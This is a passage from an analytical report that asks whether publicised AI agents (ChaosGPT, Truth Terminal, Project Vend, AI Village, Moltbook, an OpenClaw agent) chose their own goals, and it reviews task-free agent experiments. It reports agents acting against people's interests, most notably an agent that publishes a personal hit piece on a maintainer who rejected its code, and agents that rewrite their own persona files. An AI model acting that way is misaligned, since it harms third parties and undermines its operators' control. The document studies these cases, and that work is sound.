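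An experimenter can apply the intervention test to an edit of SOUL.md by copying the agent just after the edit, restoring the old file in one copy, and running both copies many times. A large distance between the two sets of runs shows that the edit changed the agent's goals. To find out what prompted the edit, the experimenter can rerun the session in which it happened without one input, such as a post the agent had just read.

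This works only if the old versions still exist. OpenClaw recommends storing the folder in git, a program that keeps past versions of files, and sets it up automatically in new workspaces on computers that have git. But git saves a version only when a person or the agent tells it to. An agent could rewrite SOUL.md five times between saves, and git would record only the last of those rewrites.

There is little systematic evidence on personas that agents edit themselves. Wilson and colleagues did not let their agents change SOUL.md, citing an earlier case of drift towards hostile behaviour, and left the study of self-modifying agents to future work.

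### An experiment with thirteen agents

What Wilson and colleagues did run, at Columbia University, resembles the intervention test in several ways. They put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. A timer woke each agent every 20 minutes, which gave about 400 sessions per agent. One control agent used the default files, apart from the shared HEARTBEAT.md, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The other twelve formed three groups of four:

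- Four agents had new persona files. Oracle was to speak rarely and cryptically, Explainer to unpack every idea in full, Contrarian to challenge any consensus and Mirror to reflect the tone of whoever it was talking to.
- Four kept the default files but ran on other models. Two used Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, one used OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and one used Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.
- Four had extra rules in AGENTS.md that gave them either wide or narrow freedom to act, and either let them keep notes between sessions or forbade it.

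The researchers counted words, question marks, phrases of disagreement such as "however", and the number of Moltbook communities where each agent posted or commented. The ranges below show the lowest and highest values among the agents in each group.

| What changed | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
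| Nothing (control) | 91.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Persona file | 9.3–261.5 | 0–23.4 | 3.2–32.7 | 4–9 |
| Model | 95.6–215.9 | 0–2.6 | 13.6–20.2 | 1–6 |
| Operating rules and memory | 66.2–93.2 | 5.0–18.6 | 4.8–7.0 | 4–11 |

The persona file had the largest effect on style. Explainer wrote 28 times as much per message as Oracle, while the wordiest of the four other models wrote a little over twice as much as the tersest. The gap is less surprising given the files, in which the researchers told Oracle that one precise sentence beats a paragraph and that it must never ask questions. Oracle averaged nine words per message and asked no questions. This is good evidence that the agents followed their persona files even on a busy public site, where other agents' posts might have influenced them more. GPT 5.4 also asked no questions, although nobody had told it not to, so that habit probably came from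 training.

Some of the paper's conclusions don't fit its figures. The researchers wrote that the choice of model had "surprisingly little effect" on how many communities an agent joined, and attributed the control's wide range to its default prompt. But the four agents on other models had the same default files as the control and joined only one, one, five and six communities, while the control joined eight. This suggests that the choice of model did affect the number.

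A difference in behavior between groups doesn't prove what caused it, because the wake-up messages differed too. The researchers told the control and persona agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the model group simply to engage with the platform, and the last group to follow its AGENTS.md rules. Comparing the control with either of the last two groups therefore mixes two changes. Comparisons within a group avoid this problem, and the spread from one community to six among agents with the same message still suggests that the model mattered.

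The findings on memory are less certain. Ghost, an agent with narrow freedom and no notes, visited eleven communities, while Sentinel, which had the same rules but kept notes, visited four. The researchers suggested that an agent without memory forms no habit of returning to the same places. But the pattern reversed in the pair with wide freedom, where the agent without notes visited five communities and the one with notes visited eight. Memory may have different effects under different rules, or the differences may be due to chance. Each condition had only one agent, and 400 sessions that share a history are much weaker evidence than 400 independent runs. OpenClaw also carried each agent's conversation over from one wake-up to the next, so deleting the note files may not have erased all of the agent's memory.

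The study's main limitation for tracing goals is that all thirteen agents had the same standing objective, to take part in Moltbook. The study measured how and where they wrote, but its tables don't record which goals they adopted, so they can't be used to calculate a distance between goals. Even "full autonomy" was an assigned rule, since the agents with wide freedom were instructed to make their own decisions about topics and not to wait for human input.

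### What a demonstration must publish

Wilson and colleagues printed their wake-up messages and configuration files, which is the only reason a reader can spot the difference in wording. Most of what other people need in order to repeat a demonstration with one source changed is equally simple to record:

- **The complete prompt** as the model received it, at the start and whenever it changed. The configuration files alone are not enough. By default, OpenClaw cuts off files longer than 20,000 characters, and it now stores heartbeat instructions outside the agent's folder.
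- **The author of each part**, including any default text that the operator left in place.
- **The exact model and its settings**, including how much randomness it uses in choosing words.
- **The version of the harness**, with its tools, timers and spending limits.
- **The starting environment**, meaning the accounts, money and data within the agent's reach, with copies of the pages it read, because live websites change.
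- **Every message from a person**, with the time it arrived, and every restart or repair.
- **Every version of the notes and persona files**, with a record of who or what made each change.
- **The number of runs**, including those that the operator abandoned or chose not to show, and the rules for deciding what goal each run had.

Operators will have to remove passwords and private correspondence before they publish. They should mark each cut so that readers can tell where the model's input contained text that is missing from the published version.

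## What well-known demonstrations claimed and what the agents were told

Few operators publish a record that complete, but enough is public about six well-known demonstrations to compare what people claimed about each agent with what someone had told it to do or trained it to say. It is also enough to work out roughly who could step in during the run and what the agent chose for itself.

### ChaosGPT

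In April 2023, an anonymous user of AutoGPT posted a video of an agent named ChaosGPT. The news site Decrypt called it "An AI Tool That Seeks to Destroy Humanity" in a headline. Vice's headline was more accurate because it included the fact that someone had asked for this. AutoGPT users type in a role and up to five goals. This user described a destructive, power-hungry and manipulative AI, and gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance, causing chaos, controlling people through manipulation and attaining immortality.

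The user had turned on continuous mode, so the program didn't wait for approval, though the user could close it at any moment. The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons, read about the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and posted threats on Twitter. It chose its searches and the wording of its tweets, but not its goal, so it belongs on the grid with the backup script, as an unsupervised agent with a given goal.

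### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is an account on X that posts text from a language model made by Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand. It became famous in October 2024 for endorsing a cryptocurrency token called GOAT. The post that did most to spread the story, reprinted by the Daily Dot, said that two AIs had created a meme and that another AI "discovered it, got obsessed, spread it like a memetic supervirus". Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, wrote that the bot had made an "apparently independent choice" to endorse the token. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, called it an AI agent that had become a millionaire, but also described the project as somewhere between performance art, alignment research and a pump-and-dump scheme.

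The bot's obsession with the meme came from its training, not from discovering the meme itself. *Slop World*, Blake Dodge's article for Pirate Wires, describes how Ayrey first had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talk to each other endlessly. His prompts had immersed one copy in themes such as self-awareness, while the other played a computer. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the pair invented a mock religion around an obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey then decided to train a model on his own exchanges with Claude, so that a copy of himself could continue the conversation. He used Llama 70b, a model that anyone can download and retrain, and only about 500 megabytes of text, according to Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

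Ayrey chose the training material and wanted a curious and reflective version of himself, but an error in his code gave far too much weight to exchanges in which Claude had refused a request, such as one for cartoons about the obscene picture. The result was what Dodge describes as a nihilistic, attention-seeking teenager with a fondness for the mock religion.

Ayrey also had a large say in what the model went on to write. "I select branches on this", he told Agnew. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, and each continuation is a branch. Someone who repeatedly picks a branch and has the model continue from it can steer the text a long way without writing any of it. For example, picking from four continuations at each of five points selects one of 4⁵ = 1,024 possible texts. Ayrey also told Dodge that he didn't let Truth Terminal tweet some things, and he later added a filter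 to reduce its dealings with cryptocurrency promoters.

Truth Terminal acquired its money less independently than the claims suggest. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had donated $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. According to the viral post, he wanted to help the AI "escape into the wild", but Helm, writing for The Information, described the gift as an apparent bid to fund Ayrey's project. Someone unconnected with the bot created the GOAT token. Ayrey then publicly asked Truth Terminal whether it endorsed the token, and it replied yes about twelve minutes later. Traders sent it free tokens, hoping for publicity. The $150 million in the viral post was the market value of all GOAT tokens, while Blockworks put the bot's own holdings at a little over $500,000 around that time.

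Truth Terminal described its goals more modestly than its admirers did. When Andreessen offered the money, it replied that it "was set up to make fart jokes, write poetry" and think about its religion, and that it should carry on doing so. A model's account of its own origins is weak evidence, but this one fits what Ayrey has said. Dodge credits the bot with reaching a certain level of success "all on its own", which is hard to reconcile with Ayrey's selection of branches, the withheld tweets and Andreessen's help. Ayrey told Agnew that he wasn't sure whether the agent was the model, the ideas in it, or the bot whose branches he selected.

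Truth Terminal goes in the supervised half of the grid. Its goals fall between given and self-chosen, since no one wrote them down as an objective. They are closer to given because Ayrey picked the training text and then picked among the results.

### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model they called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In its report that June, Anthropic presented the project as a glimpse of a future in which AI models are "autonomously running things in the real economy". This is a claim about operating without supervision, and Anthropic supported it by printing much of the system prompt. Claudius was first told that it owned a vending machine, and then: "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". It was also told that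 it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius closely resembles the imaginary shop agent. The companies set the objective, and the agent decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who wrote to it on the office's chat system. After one employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, Claudius began stocking what it called specialty metal items. After another suggested a service for ordering unusual products in advance, it set one up.

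Many of these choices were poor. Claudius sold the tungsten cubes below cost, gave discount codes to anyone who argued for one, and turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. The shop lost money, but that doesn't mean the agent had a goal of losing money, just as a bad chess move doesn't show that the player wants to lose. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to please customers. If so, training gave the agent an aim that competed with the one in its system prompt, and Anthropic hadn't meant that aim to apply to discounts.

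People were more involved in the run than "autonomously" suggests. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for a fee. They also played the wholesalers without telling the agent, Claudius, so every order it emailed went to the people running the experiment. They could have stopped any purchase, although the project was meant to let mistakes happen. Claudius therefore counts as largely unsupervised, but it did not choose its own goal.

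A later episode fits that description less well. In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, another agent acted as Claudius's chief executive. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night discussing "eternal transcendence". These discussions did not help sell snacks, and no one had asked for them. But drifting into a topic is not clearly the same as choosing a goal, and the habit probably came from training. Ayrey told Dodge that about a third of his 9,000 conversations between models had also ended up on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism.

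### The AI Village's acts of kindness

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, received an email expressing "deep gratitude for your extraordinary contributions to computing". The sender was Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model taking part in the AI Village. Pike published a furious reply aimed at the people who build such systems. The public claim in this case came from the email itself, which read as though a grateful agent had decided to write to someone it admired.

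Sage, a non-profit organisation, runs the AI Village. It gives agents from several companies their own computers and email accounts, along with a shared chat, and lets the public watch. Sage also sets the agents' goals, and the goal that day was to do random acts of kindness. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, used the public record of the session to reconstruct what the agent had done. It picked Pike, found his email address in the technical details of a change he had once made to Go's code, and wrote and sent the message. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, and Anders Hejlsberg, who created C# and TypeScript, received similar messages.

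"Random acts of kindness" is a broader goal than making a profit. The agents had to decide what counted as kindness, who should benefit and how. This is a real choice about content, much like the one an operator leaves open with "do something worthwhile". But a thank-you letter is a very ordinary interpretation of the phrase, and agents with email accounts tend to send email whatever their goal. By Sage's count, the village's Claude agents had sent about 300 messages to charities and games journalists over two weeks that autumn, while working on quite different goals.

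No one approved the email to Pike before it went out. Sage's staff could pause the agents or rewrite their instructions. After the complaints, Adam Binksmith of Sage said the team had told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Willison thought a person should have been deciding whether to send messages to strangers from the start. The case belongs in the cell for unsupervised agents with a given goal, though the goal was closer to self-chosen than Claudius's was.

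### Moltbook

One person or team ran the agents in each of the first four cases, but Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had thousands of operators. It opened in late January 2026, and within days people were sharing screenshots of agents that claimed to be conscious, preached a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism or declared humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former director of AI, called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

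The agents' instructions came from several sources. Owners supplied the persona and operating files, or left OpenClaw's defaults in place. Moltbook supplied another file, SKILL.md, with directions for using the site and suggestions for posts. These included sharing something the agent had helped "your human" with that day, asking for advice on a tricky problem, or starting a discussion about the life of an AI agent. Owners could also tell an agent directly what to post.

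*When Agents Talk* calls the result "delegated agency" and states that owners determine what an agent believes and which topics it takes up. That is too strong for an owner who left the default files unchanged. It also fits poorly with instructions that give a direction but hardly any content, such as those described by an agent quoted in Blockworks' *Crypto's final use case*. The agent reported that its owner had told it to explore Moltbook and had added, "Be you, man. Evolve."

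Li recounts that security researchers at Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, with about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let strangers, not just owners, post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

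To estimate how much of the rest was human work, Li used the timer that wakes OpenClaw agents. Moltbook's file told agents to check the site at intervals of four hours or more. An agent that posts only when its timer fires should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who steps in will make them uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = σ / μ

Here μ is the average time between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation, or how far the gaps typically lie from that average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV well above 1. Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first fourteen days and calculated the CoV for every agent with at least five posts.

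| CoV | Agents | Share | Li's classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| Above 1.0 | 5,387 | 54.8% | Human-influenced |

These shares apply to 9,838 agents. Another 46,094, or 82% of the total, had posted too rarely for Li to classify. Li therefore identified about 3% of all the agents on the site as autonomous and 10% as human-influenced, and left the rest undetermined.

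An agent's posting can also look irregular without any human influence. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap when its owner's laptop is off. Over 20 gaps, the average is 6 hours and the standard deviation is about 8.7, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is about 1.45, which classifies the agent as human-influenced. Moltbook itself was offline for about 44 hours in early February. Unless the calculation excludes that outage, many otherwise regular agents would be misclassified in the same way.

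Li treats that shutdown as the main evidence for the method. When the site came back, every agent needed its owner to log it in again, and Li argues that the agents under human direction returned first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. But Li also writes that timer-driven agents "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged", and reports an unusually high autonomous share of 47.9% for the days after the restart. The overall figure of 36.9% is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8% in the main result. Even if the irregular agents did return first, this may only mean that their owners were paying more attention, not that they were writing the posts.

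Li then looked for the first appearance of six viral themes and found that none started with an agent in the autonomous group. The earliest posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing. The first anti-human manifesto came from an agent in the unclear range, but such posts fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, and Li took this as a sign that they had depended on people. Li traced talk of "my human" to the wording of SKILL.md and reached no verdict on claims of a secret language.

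That last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the six first authors by their timing. Four agents drawn at random from all the classifiable ones would include none from the autonomous group about 51% of the time (0.847⁴). The falls in popularity are weak evidence too, since five of the themes fell by more than half, including the one that came from the site's own file. Li also argues that the first post on consciousness was too sophisticated for an AI to have written unprompted, but a 2026 language model can easily write essays linking neuroscience and quantum computing.

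A more basic problem is that timing measures supervision, while the viral claims were about goals. Li's measure would classify an agent as autonomous even if its persona file instructed it to preach Crustafarianism every four hours. An agent that chose its own subject would count as human-influenced if its owner prompted it to "post something" at irregular times. Li found no significant link between an agent's timing and the promotional or formulaic content of its posts, as one would expect if supervision and choice of goals are separate scales.

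The text the agents received is better evidence about goals. Moltbook's own file, SKILL.md, included an invitation to discuss the life of an AI agent, and consciousness is an obvious subject for such a discussion. The religion is harder to explain this way. OpenClaw's lobster mascot may have suggested the theme, but SKILL.md contains no instruction to found a church. An owner may have told an agent to found one, or an agent told to be itself may have thought of it. We can't tell which without the prompt for that session. Moltbook's agents therefore fall in both rows of the grid, mostly in the left-hand column, with an unknown number further to the right.

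### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

One OpenClaw agent left a more complete record. In February 2026, using an account named MJ Rathbun, it proposed a small change to Matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, rejected the change because the project wanted a person to take responsibility for each contribution and had reserved that task for newcomers. In response, the agent went through his record as a programmer and published a blog post that named him in the title, accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice, and speculated that he felt threatened.

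Shambaugh wrote on his blog that after he rejected an AI agent's code, it "autonomously wrote and published a personalized hit piece about me" to shame him into accepting the code. He didn't know at the time who ran the agent or what its instructions were.

The operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the account along with the agent's SOUL.md. The operator had asked the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own timers, and keep a blog about its work and its dealings with other programmers. Most of the operator's messages were a few words long. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. The operator said that no one had told the agent to attack Shambaugh and that no one had read the post before it went online.

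Like OpenClaw's default, the persona file starts by telling the agent that it is not a chatbot. It then calls the agent a "scientific programming God". Several of its rules, such as those on strong opinions, brevity and swearing, closely match the prompt that OpenClaw's developers offer to users who want a livelier agent. Another rule, headed "Don't stand down", doesn't come from that prompt. It tells the agent to push back and not to let humans or AIs bully it. The file also tells the agent not to be obnoxious or leak private information, and describes everything else as "fair game".

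The origin of "Don't stand down" matters because the line comes close to describing what the agent did. The operator didn't know which lines the agent had changed itself, and suspected that its early time on Moltbook had led to changes in its files. If the agent wrote the line, it wrote part of the text that pushed it towards the attack, though under the influence of whatever it had been reading.

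The operator's account is self-serving, since anyone who had ordered the attack would have reason to deny it, and no one has been able to verify all of it. Shambaugh found that the agent was active day and night at regular intervals around the time of the post, and he put the probability that it had acted without direction at about 75%, which seems reasonable. The tone of the post also fits the file, so there is little need to suppose a person dictated it. The agent goes in the unsupervised row. It was given the objective of fixing scientific software, but the attack is harder to classify.

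### The six cases side by side

| Case | What people supplied | Who could step in | What the agent chose | Place on the grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChaosGPT | Five goals, including destroying humanity | The user, by closing the program | Searches and tweets | Unsupervised, given goal |
| Truth Terminal | Training text, then a choice among outputs | Ayrey, who selected branches and withheld some tweets | Wording, jokes, a yes to the token | Supervised, between given and self-chosen |
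| Project Vend | An instruction to make a profit | Andon Labs, which handled every order | Stock, prices, discounts | Largely unsupervised, given goal |
| AI Village | "Random acts of kindness" | Sage, which changed the instructions afterwards | Whom to thank, and how | Unsupervised, broad given goal |
| Moltbook | Persona files, suggested topics, direct requests | Owners and, for a time, strangers | Varies, and mostly unknown | Both rows, mostly given goals |
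| Shambaugh | A job fixing software and a combative persona | The operator, who seldom did | The target and the attack | Unsupervised, given objective, disputed subgoal |

None of the six demonstrations fits squarely in the cell for unsupervised agents with self-chosen goals, although the boldest public claims imply that some do. Anthropic mainly described how long an agent could run a business, and the published prompt supports that description. The viral accounts of Truth Terminal and Moltbook were instead about what the agents wanted, and the agents' instructions and training weaken those claims the most.

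### The case for a significant choice

Shambaugh's case is probably the strongest evidence that these agents did choose something important. If the operator is telling the truth, no person named him, proposed an attack or saw the text in advance. The agent presented a routine rejection as prejudice, looked for material about him and published the result where his colleagues and future employers could find it. An employee who did this would get little sympathy for pointing out that the boss had set the overall task. A subgoal can do more harm than the objective it serves, so an agent's choice of subgoals can be important.

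Ayrey meant Truth Terminal to be an earnest copy of himself, and the bot's fixations largely surprised him. A person can supply the training text without deciding on the goals. *When Agents Talk* makes a related point about Moltbook, where agents react to one another and to what the site shows them, which can lead to outcomes "that no single human directly controls". If any trace of human text meant that a goal wasn't self-chosen, no language model could have a self-chosen goal, and there would be no reason to examine individual agents for one.

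This is a good argument that the agents made consequential choices, but a less convincing one that they chose their own goals. In its post about Shambaugh, the agent argued that he should have accepted the code, so the post can be read as a crude attempt to get the code accepted, which was the agent's job. The operator had asked the agent to blog about its dealings with other programmers, and its persona file contained an instruction to push back. People had supplied each of these elements, but the agent combined them.

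The agent's next actions are also evidence against its having formed a new aim of its own. It soon published an apology and kept offering changes to other projects. If it had dropped the bug-fixing to campaign against Matplotlib's maintainers, or against gatekeeping in general, the case would be much closer to that of the shop agent compiling its dictionary. The attack looks more like a subgoal that the operator would not have approved, perhaps mixed with an aim to defend itself that came partly from the file. Testing copies of the agent with and without "Don't stand down" could help narrow down the explanation.

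These six cases would not show how often agents choose their own goals, even if it were certain whether the agent did so in each one. They are included because they became famous, and people share stories about agents that seem to have a will of their own. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 agents adopt a strange aim, and the news covers half of those and one in a thousand of the rest. The news would then cover five strange cases and about ten ordinary ones. About a third of the famous agents would have adopted a strange aim, compared with one in a thousand of all agents.

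The bias can also lead to undercounting, because reporters will probably never cover an agent that takes up a harmless project on someone's home computer. Measuring how often agents choose their own goals would require a sample of agents selected before anyone knew what they would do, along with a record of their prompts. Only the Moltbook study has anything like such a sample, and it lacks the prompts.

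## What agents do when nobody gives them a task

Task-free runs, in which researchers keep an agent running without assigning it a task, come closer to such a sample. The researchers pick the models before anyone knows what the agents will do, report the dull runs as well as the strange ones, and usually publish the prompt. An agent without a task may still have instructions, though, and these affect its behavior a good deal.

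### Programs that generate goals

Researchers were building programs that pick their own goals long before language models could use tools. Much of this work was in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. A programmer normally ties the reward to a task, such as winning at chess, but in autotelic reinforcement learning the program generates possible goals, selects some and practises reaching them. "Autotelic" combines the Greek words for "self" and "goal", and *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) uses it for an agent's ability to choose its own goals.

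The program still needs some reason to prefer one goal to another. One option is to reward it for being surprised. The program predicts what it will observe next (ŝ), compares this with what it does observe (s), and receives the size of the error as its reward:

r = |s − ŝ|

Suppose a robot can either watch television static or practise rolling a ball. Its average error on the static stays at 0.9 however long it watches, while its error on the ball falls from 0.6 to 0.4 with practice. If the programmer rewards error, the robot will watch static forever. If the programmer instead rewards learning progress, meaning the fall in error, the robot earns a reward of 0.2 for the ball and nothing for the static, so it practises with the ball. Nobody assigns the robot a task in either case, but the programmer's choice of reward formula determines which activity it chooses.

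*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field's methods can produce varied behaviour without a fixed task, but that engineers still define what counts as progress, whether as prediction error, novelty or something else. This measure has much the same role as the motivations an engineer gave Luck and d'Inverno's factory robot.

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues released in 2023, played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. It used a language model instead of a numerical reward. The designers prompted the model to propose one task after another, and the system saved working code in a library for later use. The model chose the individual tasks, but the designers had assigned it the job of proposing them.

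Agents built for everyday work can be set up similarly. In a test reported in *GenericAgent* (2026), the harness started an agent without an explicit task when its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent chose from inspection and self-improvement routines that its developers had written, under a policy that ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

### Szeider's eighteen runs

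Szeider gave his agents only a prompt, with no goal generator of this kind. He called each one "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and wrote that it "must proactively choose what to explore". He therefore told the agents to explore but let them choose the subject, much like an operator who writes "do something worthwhile".

He ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In "systematic production", the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In "methodological self-inquiry", it ran experiments on itself. In "recursive conceptualization", it philosophised about its own nature.

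| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One of the o3 agents said its objective was to "build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". The last two words came from Szeider's prompt, but the agent itself chose to study ant colonies, which no one had mentioned. Ants find good routes by following trails of chemicals called pheromones, and programmers have imitated this to solve routing problems. The agent proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, wrote an algorithm that used it, analysed a toy network with two routes and planned a simulation. It couldn't run its code, so it checked the code by hand and found four bugs.

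The operator had more influence on Gemini-B, one of the runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent first asked what it was for. The operator said the aim was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them", and stressed that the agent had to generate its own goals. The agent then picked emergence as its first topic. The operator approved its definition, supplied standard examples and mentioned the controversy over emergence in AI.

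Gemini-B went on to treat itself as an example of emergence and tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would start the next cycle by writing to the operator, but it started by reading its notes. The test seems to have been the agent's idea, but the topic is harder to credit to it, since the operator had used the word "emergence" shortly before. The operator also redirected one of the Opus runs by questioning the agent's comparison with Gödel's theorems, and the agent then turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories.

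The choice of model also mattered. Three of the six models showed the same pattern in all three of their runs. If the 18 pattern labels had been shuffled among the runs at random, any one model would have had about a 9% chance of this. But Szeider drew the categories from the same runs and reports no blind or independent labelling, and some cases are borderline. For example, a Gemini run classed as philosophy produced a design for a "Generative Hypertext Engine", which sounds like a project.

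Szeider also set the randomness of the models' output low, which should make repeated runs more alike. That can't fully explain the consistency, because he set it to zero for both GPT-5 and Grok 4, and Grok's three runs fell into three different patterns.

The agents' surroundings probably encouraged introspection, since they could not run programs or change anything outside their own memory and so had little else to study. Szeider also reported that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. The lack of requests is mildly informative, since agents could have asked the operator for more tools. It is less informative that none tried to keep running, because they had no obvious means of doing so.

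### A small model that set itself exercises

Nachkov and colleagues required their agent to choose a task. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and had tools for reading, writing and listing files. At the start of each run, the harness prompted the agent to write down a task, taking its long-term notes into account. If the user had supplied a task, the agent could keep, change or replace it. The agent then solved the task and saved a summary for the next run. The researchers also used the system prompt to tell the agent to be curious and explore its files, which they called "programmed curiosity".

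When left to choose, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker, a temperature converter, a program to recognise prime numbers and several more for perfect and square numbers. These are familiar exercises for people learning to program. The researchers think the agent chose them because they are common in the model's training data, which seems right. None of them was named in the prompt, but that doesn't make them original goals.

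Small changes to the prompt had large effects. The agent didn't look through its files unless the system prompt encouraged it to, and when it did, it often got stuck reading the same ones. If it recorded the result of a task but not the task itself, it was liable to set itself the same task again in the next run. It produced the most varied tasks when the researchers told it to save the task, the actions and the outcome together. A user could also steer it towards newer ideas, but the agent didn't save the advice, so the effect soon wore off.

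The researchers tested one small model, so their findings may not hold for larger ones. They described its behaviour without counting how often each kind occurred. Still, the findings illustrate how an agent can appear to have a lasting interest, for instance in square numbers, because it has no record of having finished with the subject.

### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos and colleagues at MIT connected Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to a simulated body on an island. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and hills of various heights, including two called the Peak and the Spire. The agent, which they named Eko, read the position and shape of every object as text and acted through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The researchers did not tell Eko that throwing the rock hard enough created extra cubes.

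The harness opened each session with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, the harness sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour, it cleared the agent's context and reset the island, but the agent kept its files, including one for knowledge and techniques and another for past events. Thirteen copies of the agent ran separately for 30 hours each, with no internet access or human intervention.

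Agent 9 discovered the trick with the rock and spent most of its fourth hour spelling its name with 31 cubes. In its fifth hour it accidentally threw the ring into the sea, then built a heart of cubes in memory of the ring. After the reset returned the ring, the agent used it as a basketball hoop. It also set up ten cubes as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. From the fifteenth hour on, it mostly laid out patterns, including several constellations.

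Eight of the thirteen agents climbed the Spire, one in the second hour and another in the thirtieth. Agent 12 never got onto any raised platform, but it drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat. Agent 3 built an imitation of Stonehenge and a tower that collapsed. It then arranged three of the fallen cubes and called the result "Hubris", according to Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026).

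Agent 10 taught itself to juggle two cubes and built a monument to mark this. It then wrote a program that reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so the agent worked out that it had been grabbing the cubes just after letting go. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

The researchers argued that the agents met four behavioural criteria for play: they made up unnecessary rules, returned to activities with variations, used objects for make-believe, and pursued goals for their own sake while remaining ready to drop them. The paper leaves open whether the agents enjoyed any of it. Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but not convinced. According to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* (2026), she told MIT Technology Review that the models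 might be playing but the paper didn't establish it, and that she wanted more evidence of the cognitive functions behind the behaviour.

### What the agents learned

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four goals, with a fresh island and one hour for each goal. They compared the results with those of thirteen copies that had the same model and harness but no experience of the island.

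| Assigned goal | Agents with 30 hours' experience | Agents with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
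| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents did worse than every newcomer | Similar scores |

Twelve cubes make only two five-cube towers, so an agent that built a third had to make more cubes with the rock. If experience made no difference, a gap of 8 to 2 or wider, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

The model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets, were the same in both groups. The advantage must therefore have come from the experienced agents' files. To test this, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's notes, then ran the edited and unedited versions five times each on every goal. They did this for three agents:

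- Agent 2 lost its notes on making cubes with the rock. It went from about six towers to two, with no change on the other goals.
- Agent 1 lost its notes on throwing while jumping, which makes a cube fly much higher. It took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire instead of 60 seconds, but it got more objects up there when free to climb, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.
- Agent 7 had written down, wrongly, that throwing cubes was a more reliable way to stack them than placing them. Without that note it built taller towers.

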